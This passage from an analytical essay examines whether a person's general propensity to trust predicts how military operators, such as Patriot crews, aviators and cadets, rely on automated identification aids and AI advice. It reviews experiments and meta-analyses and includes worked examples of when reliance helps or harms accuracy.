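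There is evidence that Patriot operators differ in other ways. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, a RAND study by Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), compared soldiers' scores on the armed forces' aptitude test with their results in simulated air battles. Higher scores had a direct and consistent effect on the outcomes. Aptitude is not trust propensity, but the result rules out the extreme claim that it makes no difference who operates the console.

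Training might also affect trusting and wary recruits differently. In the workplace studies, people with a higher propensity to trust were somewhat less likely to break rules. If trusting recruits also follow the instruction to trust Patriot more readily, the Army's teaching would widen the gap between the two groups. It could instead close the gap by raising wary recruits' trust to the same level. Both are plausible, and the accident records don't show which happened.

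Defenders of the institutional view can reply that whole crews and procedures failed together. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If only unusually credulous people made such mistakes, and one operator in ten were that credulous, the probability of all three places having one by chance would be 1 in 1,000, so a shared cause is much more likely.

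Training may not be the shared cause, however. Radar interference may have given all three sites the same false picture, in which case they agreed mostly because of the machine. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that soldiers in the F/A-18 case violated standard launch procedures, although the official summary gave no details. This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's claim that the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do, unless their training already differed from the written procedures.

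Evidence from after the war strengthens the reply. When the Army tested new Patriot software with a unit that had been through a special training programme, Hawley saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, occur "all-too-frequent[ly]". Crews had again completed the scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Because the same errors recurred in a test, away from the confusion of the invasion, they are hard to blame on the personalities of a few people in 2003. Operators within the test unit may still have differed, with some catching false tracks that others accepted.

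## Whether findings about trust in people apply to machines

Most of the data on trust propensity come from people rating other people, usually their managers and colleagues. A Patriot operator, however, has to decide whether to believe what a screen shows. The workplace figures apply to that decision only if people trust machines much as they trust each other, and if those who are more trusting of people also tend to be more trusting of machines.

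### Reasons to expect similar results

Operators can do most of what Colquitt and colleagues counted as risk taking. They can defer to an aid or stop checking it. A Patriot crew can also delegate the decision to fire by putting the system in automatic mode, or reject a safeguard by keeping the launchers ready when it could leave them on standby.

People also tend to treat machines socially, an idea psychologists call the "computers are social actors" view. Hancock and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of trust between people cites research showing that users apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Long or frequent use seems to strengthen the habit, so it may be stronger in operators, who spend whole shifts at their consoles.

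*Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) reports an online trust game in which 1,077 Americans trusted opponents described as robots or AIs as much as other opponents. Players trusted opponents named "jdrx894" more than opponents named "Michael". But equal averages do not show that the same individuals trust both humans and machines. If half the players trusted only humans and the other half only machines, the averages would match, but a high score on a questionnaire about trust in people would not indicate trust in machines.

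Hancock and colleagues argue that the results of their 2023 meta-analysis can be extended to machines, although only 60 of its 2,185 effect sizes came from experiments. They reason that the characteristics of the trusting person and the situation can be the same whether the other party is human or not, and that machines, like people, can be reliable, transparent or well regarded. Because automation usually has a subservient role, they think the best current comparison is a supervisor's trust in a subordinate. That trust correlated at 0.58 with the subordinate's reliability (2 samples) and 0.38 with performance (12 samples), both of which have obvious equivalents in an identification aid.

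This comparison, however, provides almost no evidence about propensity. Only one study related supervisors' propensity to their trust in subordinates, and it found a correlation of 0.10. The 2007 meta-analysis does not help, because its breakdown covers only trust in leaders and coworkers. The comparison also suits some military users better than others. A commander who asks Maven for strike options may well treat it like a junior staff officer, but the Army taught Patriot crews to follow the machine, which is not how people usually treat subordinates.

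The 2023 data suggest that the effect of propensity is fairly stable in trust between people. Its correlation of 0.22 with perceived trustworthiness varied across ten samples no more than chance would predict, and this stability makes it a better candidate for extension to machines. Propensity also correlated at 0.32 with self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own abilities, though in only two samples. If that holds for operators, it could reduce over-reliance, since people who are confident in their own judgement have less need of a machine's.

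### What a machine lacks

The 1995 definition requires the trusted party to appear to act by choice, and some machines come closer to this than others. A conversational assistant that explains its advice may seem to choose what it does, while a label beside a radar track hardly does.

Choice matters because much of the risk in trusting a colleague comes from what the colleague might choose to do. Mayer and colleagues argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. An identification aid has no motives, so an operator who knows that it mislabels low-flying helicopters can rely on it for everything else without wondering about its intentions.

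If benevolence and integrity drop out, propensity may matter less. In the workplace data it was linked most strongly to perceived integrity (0.29) and least strongly to perceived ability (0.15), so trusting people differ from wary ones mainly in how honest and fair they think others are. Propensity's total effect on trust was about 0.27 when it could shape all three perceptions. With ability as the only one left, and the other links unchanged, the total would be

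0.12 + (0.15 × 0.39) ≈ 0.18

This is a rough estimate, since nothing guarantees that the remaining links would be the same for a machine.

People do answer questions about a machine's morals, though. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, asked 669 British adults to rate the same 47 statements about humans and about "automated technological systems". When asked directly, participants said about 35 per cent of the benevolence and integrity statements could not be answered for machines, but their ratings of those statements followed the same pattern as the rest. Scholz and colleagues conclude that people attribute such qualities to machines automatically and deny it on reflection. However, people who like technology may also agree with anything favourable about it. Ratings of machines' competence, benevolence and integrity were so closely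 correlated that the data fit either explanation.

Benevolence and integrity may also belong to the people behind the machine. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026), a survey of 923 Swiss adults, found that trust in AI providers and regulators influenced people's trust in AI itself, which in turn influenced how much AI involvement they would accept. An operator might reason that the Army would not field software that endangers friendly aircraft. That is ordinary trust in an institution, so the workplace findings on trust in leaders may apply quite well. But an institution's good intentions are weak evidence that its software is safe. The Army presumably never wanted Patriot to shoot down a friendly Tornado, yet it fielded the system with faults that its own tests had revealed.

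### Do people who trust others also trust machines?

Scholz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between propensity to trust people and propensity to trust machines, after correcting for measurement error in the questionnaires. The two tendencies overlap but are not the same. Someone above the median on one has a 65 per cent chance of being above the median on the other, according to the arcsine formula.

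Using identical wording for both questionnaires may have raised the figure, because some people agree with most statements whatever they are about. The researchers included negatively worded statements to limit this. The review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study by Kraus and colleagues in which people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more, which suggests a common factor behind both.

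Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, found almost no correlation between the two kinds of trust among 90 young men in China. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2, but even 0.2 would be weaker than the British correlation. The difference may come from the questions. Montag and colleagues measured trust in AI with one general statement and with ratings of particular products, including Siri, a self-driving car and several human-like robots. Opinions of particular products depend on much besides a person's propensity to trust. The samples also differed in country, age and sex.

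The link between trust in people and trust in machines might even be negative in some settings. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) cites a finding that people with little trust in others are more likely to trust AI, because they see it as objective and accurate. An operator who doubts the competence of the neighbouring battery may therefore trust what the screen shows.

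Even with the British figure of 0.45, questionnaires about trust in people would predict little about risk taking with machines. Suppose propensity to trust machines has a correlation of 0.15 with risk taking at a console, the same as that between propensity to trust people and risk taking at work. If trust in people is linked to risk taking at the console only through its overlap with trust in machines, their correlation is 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.07. An operator with above-median trust in people would then have a 52 per cent chance of taking more risk than the median operator.

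Questionnaires about trust in machines should predict trust in robots better than questionnaires about trust in people. After the British participants watched short videos of two robots, the machine scale did predict how trustworthy they rated the robots, and how willing they were to use them, better than the human scale. It had no such advantage when participants said how much of £10 they would send to a stranger or a robot in an imaginary investment game. Both scales predicted both amounts, and neither was noticeably better for its own kind of partner. This is weak evidence about behaviour because nobody played for money or met the partner.

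### When a human adviser and a machine disagree

In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other. Automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. A general readiness to trust cannot explain the second pilot's choice, because he had to rely on either the controller or the machine.

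*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a study of this kind of conflict, in which 126 students had to pick the safest route for a convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showed where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active, which implicitly favoured one route. An intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Before the task, the students responded to ten statements about their general trust in people, such as "I believe in human goodness". Afterwards, they rated their trust in the map and in the officer.

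Students one standard deviation above average in general trust rated their trust in the officer 0.50 standard deviations higher and their trust in the map 0.33 higher, holding perceived risk and workload fixed. The general trust questions were all about people, but the answers were still about two-thirds as strongly related to trust in the map as to trust in the officer. This is probably the most direct support for applying the workplace findings to machines. The figure for the map is also higher than the uncorrected workplace correlation of 0.20 between propensity and trust. That is expected when nobody has seen the adviser before, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

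This result concerns attitudes. The students also chose a route, but Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn did not analyse whether more trusting students were more likely to take the map's advice. The students filled in all the questionnaires in one session, which can inflate the links between them. Since general trust raised trust in the officer more than trust in the map, more trusting students may have been slightly more inclined to reject the map's advice.

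Students who saw the task as riskier trusted the officer more, but not the map, and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. In an earlier experiment with 40 people, Lyons and Stokes found that participants relied more on automation when the risk was higher. Both results could hold if people rely more on a machine in dangerous situations without trusting it more. The results may also differ because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk themselves, whereas the students only reported how risky the task felt.

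Whether people trust a person or a machine more depends on the person and the task. Zhang and colleagues found that both Chinese and American participants trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant ones. By that ranking, an operator might believe a crewmate over an automated aid, but the aid over an unfamiliar voice on a radio relay. In Michel and Siegrist's survey, Swiss respondents rated how much of a task AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). They wanted an AI share of 62 for weather forecasts but only 22 for court judgments. Choosing a convoy route may seem more like forecasting the weather, and deciding whether to fire more like judging a court case.

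### When more reliance helps and when it harms

Even if people trusted machines exactly as they trust colleagues, the workplace data would still measure only reliance, because they do not separate deserved from undeserved trust. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped. A measure of reliance alone would give the pilots a higher score than the mill operators, but it would not show that both groups were wrong.

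A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 80 per cent of aircraft correctly. The operator follows the aid in a share *q* of cases, chosen without regard to whether the aid is right, and uses their own judgement in the rest. If the aid is right in a share *a* of cases, the share the operator gets right is

*qa* + (1 − *q*) × 0.80

The table shows what happens when a more trusting operator follows the aid in 60 per cent of cases instead of 40.

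| | Follows the aid in 40% of cases | Follows the aid in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right 95% of the time | 86% correct | 89% correct |
| Aid is right 60% of the time | 72% correct | 68% correct |

Trust improves performance only when the aid is better than the operator. The same rise in reliance produces three more correct answers per 100 with the good aid and four fewer with the poor one.

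The positive workplace correlation between trust and task performance (0.33) may therefore mean only that most colleagues are competent enough to be worth relying on. Colquitt and colleagues also give two reasons why trust should improve performance. The first is that trust builds a relationship in which people return favours. This does not apply to a classifier, whose performance does not depend on whether the operator trusts it. The second is that people who need not monitor their colleagues can concentrate on their own work. This could apply to machines, but checking the aid is a large part of an air-defence operator's own work.

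A more trusting operator can also be more likely to fire on an airliner that the aid has labelled hostile, even with a better overall record. Suppose that when the 95 per cent accurate aid is wrong, the operator's own judgement is still right 80 per cent of the time. An operator who follows the aid 40 per cent of the time gets 48 per cent of these cases right. One who follows it 60 per cent of the time has the better overall record but gets only 32 per cent of these cases right.

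## Whether trust scores predict what operators do

Trusting an aid leads to a wrong shot only if it changes what the operator does. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured trust and reliance (which it calls "dependence") separately. People who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more, and the average correlation was quite low. Some researchers nevertheless treat how often people use a machine as a measure of how much they trust it. Since propensity to trust is supposed to affect behaviour mainly by raising trust, the weak correlation limits how much of operators' behaviour propensity can explain.

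### People who trust a machine more use it only slightly more

In an earlier version of the review, reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found 14 articles with both a trust questionnaire and a record of behaviour, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its advice. The average correlation between trust and behaviour was 0.15, and individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. By the arcsine formula, this average means that someone with above-median trust in a machine had about a 55 per cent chance of relying on it more than the median person.

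Colquitt and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.15, but between propensity to trust and risk taking. Their correlation between workplace trust and risk taking, which is the one to compare with Patton's, was 0.34 before correction. The correlation between trust and behaviour was therefore less than half as large for machines as for colleagues. The difference may come partly from the methods, because many workplace studies asked the same people about their trust and their behaviour, while Patton accepted only objective measures of use.

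The extremes of the range are weak evidence, since 0.71 comes from six people and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.97. The two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave correlations of 0.30 for a system that did less of the work and 0.09 for one that did more. Some groups also appear several times among the 25 correlations Patton lists. Still, the unweighted average is about 0.15 and the average weighted by sample size is about 0.16, so the small studies hardly affect the average.

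The correlations in Patton's list differ by type of behaviour, which the average does not show. Nine of them concern accepting that all is well when the aid raises no alarm, and all nine are positive, from 0.11 to 0.47. Ten concern acting on the aid's alarms or advice, and four of those are negative. Trust may therefore be more consistently associated with errors of omission than with errors of commission. This is tentative, because the correlations come from few studies and do not separate right advice from wrong.

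Yu found a corrected correlation of 0.25 between people's propensity to trust others and their trust in AI. If propensity affects use only through trust, and trust correlates with use at 0.15, then propensity would correlate with use at 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04. An operator with above-median propensity would then have a 51 per cent chance of using the machine more than the median operator.

### Changing the machine changes trust more than use

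In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Trust and dependence also generally rose and fell together in the six articles in Patton's earlier version that varied reliability.

Trust and use can rise together even if they are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose a software update raises every operator's trust rating by 10 points and their use of the aid by 5. The operator with the highest rating may still be the one who uses the aid least.

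The experiments suggest that a battery commander who surveys crews about their trust in an updated aid could expect the answers to overstate how much their behavior has changed. If the same ratio holds when reliability falls, crews who report a large loss of trust may start checking the aid only a little more.

### Trust and looking away

Many errors of omission begin when an operator fails to watch the machine, so researchers have also compared trust with eye movements. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), a team from Old Dominion University and NASA, combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They separated trust based on a machine's performance from trust based on its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated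 task less often. The team found no such relation for the other two kinds of trust.

Performance-based trust resembles perceived ability, the quality most weakly linked to propensity in the workplace data (0.15). If the same holds for machines, a trusting disposition has the least influence on the kind of trust associated with operators looking away.

Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, based on three correlations from only 41 people. Patton excluded a study of 45 people in which those with more trust looked up extra information more often (a correlation of 0.35), because clicking for information takes more effort than glancing at a display. Including that study brings the average to −0.14. The excluded study may be more relevant to air-defence operators, since a radio check also takes effort.

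### Seventeen Army aviators

Few studies have compared serving military personnel's propensity to trust with their behavior. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) did so at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They recruited 17 active-duty aviators, 16 of them men, with an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours each.

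The aviators first completed Jessup's six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust machines. After training, they did four trials of about five minutes each on a flight simulation. Each trial had four tasks running at once: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, which counted as delegation. When performance on a task dropped too far, the screen prompted them to switch on its automation, and doing so counted as compliance. Reliance was the share of time that the automation was on.

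The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two, in random order. The researchers also varied the order of easy and hard periods. Aviators rated their workload during the trials and, after each one, filled in a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in the automation.

Propensity predicted stated trust (*p* = 0.047), but neither predicted use. A *p* value is the probability of seeing a relation at least that strong by chance if none exists, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

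| Possible influence | Switching on unprompted | Following a prompt | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | *p* = 0.738 | *p* = 0.716 | *p* above 0.48 |
| Stated trust | *p* = 0.990 | *p* = 0.386 | *p* above 0.48 |
| Workload | – | *p* below 0.001 | – |
| Type of task | *p* below 0.001 | *p* above 0.10 | – |

Ranes and colleagues say in their summary that every *p* value for trust and use was above 0.48, but the value for stated trust and prompts was 0.386, which is still far from significant.

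Delegation varied widely by task. Aviators switched on automation unprompted in 87 per cent of cases for managing resources and 75 per cent for tracking, but only 37 per cent for radio calls and 35 per cent for monitoring systems. The average workload rating was about 21 when aviators followed a prompt and 16 when they did not. This relation held, although less strongly, under a second statistical method suited to small samples (*p* = 0.036). Automation tended to stay on longer when aviators had chosen it themselves than when they had followed a prompt.

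Using the automation mostly helped. The task score rose by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time that the automation was on, though aviators did not report a lighter workload. In this simulation, leaving the automation off was therefore more likely to be a mistake than using it. Turning automation on is also different from accepting a wrong recommendation, so even a strong correlation between trust propensity and use would have shown only that propensity predicts reliance, not over-reliance.

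### What seventeen people can show

A result of "no significant relation" may mean that there is no relation or that the study was too small to find it. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relation that really exists. For a simple correlation *r* and a significance threshold of 5 per cent, the number of people needed is approximately

*n* = 3 + (2.80/artanh *r*)²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the threshold, and 0.84, which sets the 80 per cent chance. The inverse hyperbolic tangent (artanh) converts correlations to a scale where chance error depends only on the number of people.

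| True correlation | People needed for an 80% chance | Chance that 17 people would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 17 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 85 | 21% |
| 0.15 | about 350 | 9% |
| 0.05 | about 3,100 | 5% |

The aviator study could therefore reliably detect only a very strong relation. If propensity correlates with use at 0.15, the figure for risk taking at work, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 91 times in 100. Even if Ranes and colleagues had found a correlation of zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from −0.48 to 0.48. Their result counts against disposition being the main influence on how aviators use automation, but it does not rule out an effect of the size found in 2007.

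The four trials give a better measure of how much each aviator uses automation, but there are still only 17 questionnaire scores to compare. Workload and task type varied for each aviator, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior on radio calls with the same person's behavior on tracking, which removed personal differences from the comparison. The study therefore tested the effect of the situation fairly well but the effect of personal differences poorly, so finding an effect only for the situation does not show that the situation matters more.

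The positive result is uncertain for the same reason. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. The link between propensity and stated trust corresponds to a barely significant correlation of about 0.49, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.79. Yu's average of 0.25 for trust in AI falls inside that interval and is probably a better estimate.

Programmed reliability did not change how much the aviators used the automation either, which seems to contradict the experiments in which higher reliability increased dependence. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough, and note that larger differences in reliability have affected reliance elsewhere. The aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference. If someone sees ten results from each system, the 70 per cent reliable system will do at least as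 well as the 90 per cent one about one time in five.

The lower reliability level was close to the point where automation stops being useful. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate that aids below about 70 to 75 per cent reliability can produce worse results than no aid. It also notes that people often use flawed automation anyway, to save mental effort for other tasks. That would have been a reasonable choice for the aviators, who had four tasks running at once.

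### Larger experiments and wrong advice

Propensity did predict use in an experiment with many more people. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 240 American adults online to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer, and then saw whether the AI had been right. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

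Before seeing any results, people who scored one point higher on a five-point propensity scale expected the AI to be about 8 percentage points more accurate. Among people with the same current belief about the AI's accuracy, an extra point of propensity also raised the log-odds of delegating by 0.29, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of delegating to 57 per cent. This result was only just significant, and the interval around the 57 per cent runs from barely above 50 to 64.

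Delegating the grammar task was clearly over-reliance, because the AI was right less often than a coin toss would have been. But Biswas and colleagues estimated one propensity effect for all three tasks together, so more trusting people may have delegated more on pictures, where it helped, and no more than others on grammar. People also chose whether to delegate before they saw the AI's answer, so the experiment didn't test whether they would recognise a wrong one.

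The experiment also gives a reason to expect differences in propensity to last. People changed their beliefs about the AI in the right direction after each result, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If the two operators in the earlier example updated their expectations this slowly, the gap between them would be 7 or 8 points after 200 known outcomes, instead of about 2.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) states, contrary to Patton and Wickens, that trust predicts reliance and therefore over-reliance. Greater reliance means over-reliance only if the extra advice that trusting people accept includes wrong advice, as it did for the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues.

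Other research on wrong advice shows that trust and acceptance can be only loosely connected. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. The paper suggests that people may accept advice because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. The dermatologists gave in to wrong advice far less often, but they were specialists working in their own field. Which group military operators resemble more probably depends on how well they can judge a radar track without the aid.

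A different trait may matter more when the advice comes with arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time when they got no feedback. Participants with a high "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thinking, were best at resisting persuasion. Biswas and colleagues measured the same trait and found no reliable effect on delegation. Thinking hard may help people find flaws in an argument but help little when an aid gives only an answer, such as an identification label, which usually comes without an explanation.

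### Why trust and behaviour come apart

Self-confidence is one reason operators with the same trust score may act differently. Suppose two operators both rate an aid at 80 out of 100, but one rates their own skill at 90 and the other at 60. The first has reason to overrule the aid, and the second has reason to follow it. In Patton's experiments, which used a warehouse-management task and a task of detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Among Biswas and colleagues' participants, about 19 more points of self-confidence on a 100-point scale offset the effect of one more point of trust propensity.

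Self-confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If use depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust would still correlate with use at 0.71. For that correlation to fall to 0.15, trust and self-confidence would have to be almost the same thing, with a correlation of about 0.95.

A higher workload can also make people check automation less without making them trust it more. In two experiments that Patton reviewed, people with a higher workload looked at the automated task less, although their trust in it was unchanged in one experiment and lower in the other. A busy operator who stops checking labels may therefore still distrust them. However, Patton found no consistent pattern across the few studies that had manipulated workload.

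When orders dictate whether operators use a system, trusting and wary operators use it equally, and the correlation between trust and use is zero. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's view that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or cannot tell how much the automation is helping. Both conditions are common at a military console, but they explain less about the aviators, who were free to switch the automation on or off.

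The aviators' trust scores may have been too similar to reveal a link with behavior. People who strongly distrust machines may not become pilots, or may quit before reaching 2,000 flight hours. If scores in a selected group vary half as much as in the general population, a correlation of 0.15 in the population shrinks to about 0.08 in the group, and detecting it would take about 1,400 people. Ranes and colleagues do not compare their aviators' scores with those of civilians, so this explanation remains possible but untested. If it is right, the armed forces also have less to gain from screening, since few of the people they screen would have extreme scores.

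Finally, trust scores come from a general questionnaire, but what an aviator does at one particular moment may depend on a radio call or a sudden turn. Averaging over many occasions removes some of that noise. If operators' behaviour correlates at 0.20 between any two occasions, an average over 16 occasions will correlate with propensity about twice as strongly as behaviour on a single occasion does. A researcher who watches one decision per operator could therefore miss a tendency that would show over a month of shifts.

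More specific questions might also help. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. Intention is closer to behaviour than trust is, but an aviator may intend to use automation and then be too busy to turn it on. The review also describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues about how people use AI, with answers sorted into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. "Thoughtless use" comes closer to over-reliance than any measure of trust, although people who don't check a machine may not realise that they aren't checking it.

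### Comparing trust and use with what the machine can do

An operator's use of an aid can be appropriate even when it doesn't match their trust in it. Suppose an aid can handle half of an operator's work. An operator who rates it at 80 out of 100 but gives it half the work trusts it too much but relies on it about the right amount. To tell that case from over-reliance, researchers need to measure the machine's capability too. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes the same point, but it did not measure performance and asked users whether their trust matched the system. That question cannot identify people who trust a system too much, because they would presumably answer yes.

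Goroza and colleagues have designed an experiment that measures all three on scales that start at zero. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with help from a robot called Otto, and can change Otto's share of the work at any time. A first round without Otto sets the belt speed so that each player can sort 80 per cent of the pieces alone. In later rounds, Otto can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time, and players rate their trust in Otto and in themselves after every 20 pieces. They also complete separate questionnaires on trust in people and trust in machines, so the experiment could show which questionnaire better predicts how much work they give Otto.

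Goroza and colleagues planned to recruit about 100 people when they published the design in 2025. By the formula above, that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.28, but only about a one in three chance for a correlation of 0.15. Otto also never sorts a piece wrongly and fails only by letting pieces pass, so players who give it too much work will miss pieces but will never have to decide whether to accept a wrong answer.

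## How often military users accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Other experiments, some involving military tasks, have shown people wrong answers from an aid. The benchmark for judging the results is how many wrong answers a person would accept while making the best possible use of the aid.

### The best use of an imperfect aid

Suppose an operator working alone classifies 70 per cent of aircraft correctly and the aid classifies 90 per cent correctly. There are only two labels, friendly and hostile, and the operator and the aid make their errors independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. In 100 cases, the aid alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27, and the operator alone is right in 0.7 × 0.1, or 7. The aid is therefore right in

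27/(27 + 7) ≈ 79%

of disagreements. An operator with nothing else to go on should accept the aid's label every time, and would then be right in 90 cases out of 100 instead of 70. The same operator would swap a correct answer for a wrong one in 7 cases out of 100. An experimenter who counted only those swaps would record automation bias in someone who had made no mistake.

Errors by the operator and the aid are seldom independent, because the same problem, such as an aircraft's dead transponder, is likely to mislead both. If both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100, instead of the 3 expected if their errors were independent, only the aid is right in 24 cases and only the operator in 4, so the aid is right in 86 per cent of disagreements. Shared errors therefore make it safer to follow the aid when the two disagree, but they also make agreement less reassuring.

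The 79 per cent figure is an average over two kinds of disagreement, which differ greatly when hostile aircraft are rare. The table shows the chance that an aircraft is hostile, assuming the operator and the aid are each as accurate on hostile aircraft as on friendly ones.

| | Half of all aircraft are hostile | 1 in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's label is hostile, operator's is friendly | 79% | 4% |
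| Aid's label is friendly, operator's is hostile | 21% | 0.3% |
| Both labels are hostile | 95% | 18% |

When almost all aircraft in the area are airliners, an operator who overrules the aid's hostile labels will nearly always be right, even though the aid is more accurate than the operator overall. Even an aircraft that both label hostile is probably friendly.

The best choice also depends on how much harm each error would do. Firing makes sense when the chance that the aircraft is hostile, multiplied by the harm of letting an attacker through, exceeds the chance that it is friendly multiplied by the harm of shooting it down. If half of all aircraft are hostile and the aid's label is the only sign that this one is, the operator should fire unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about four times as bad as letting an attacker through. If only 1 in 100 is hostile, the operator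 should hold fire unless letting an attacker through is more than about 26 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Reasonable commanders could disagree about those ratios, and therefore about which rejections count as under-reliance.

### Nine thousand civilians identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each whether they had been right.

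In each of the ten test rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers actually chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was no better than a coin toss.

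People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected those with a little knowledge of AI to follow AI advice most, because beginners often overestimate what they understand. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice rises from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent at the top.

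The evidence that switching rises with the index score is stronger than the evidence that it later falls. The model's coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The model predicts the 16 per cent figure for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, for which it predicts about 19 per cent. The raw averages start to fall earlier, near the middle of the sample, so there may well be a real decline. Its size among people who know a lot about AI is uncertain because so few of them took the survey. Switching also includes changes to the right answer, so it measures reliance in general rather than over-reliance.

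The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. The researchers scored trust in AI from seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister", with higher scores for more favourable answers. They write that more trusting people were more likely to rely on an AI's recommendation. However, the coefficient for "Normalized AI Sentiment" is negative in all four of the preprint's regression models for AI advice (from −0.20 to −0.35), though significant at the 5 per cent level in only one. This agrees with the researchers' claim if higher values mean less favourable views and contradicts it if they mean more favourable ones, but the preprint doesn't specify which.

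The effect is tiny, so the dispute over its sign matters less. If the variable varies as much as the trust score does, a person one standard deviation above average would switch about 1 percentage point more or less often than the average person. Skill made a bigger difference. After AI advice, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

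Trust also seems to have affected how people used information about the adviser. People with above-average trust switched noticeably more often when the instructions described the algorithm as well tested, but this description made little difference to those with below-average trust. A general readiness to trust AI may therefore affect reliance partly by making people receptive to reassurance about a particular system.

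### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how soldiers treat wrong advice from a machine, because cadets have had military training and will soon be officers, though they are not yet operators.

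The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the aircraft against an on-screen guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of switching when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

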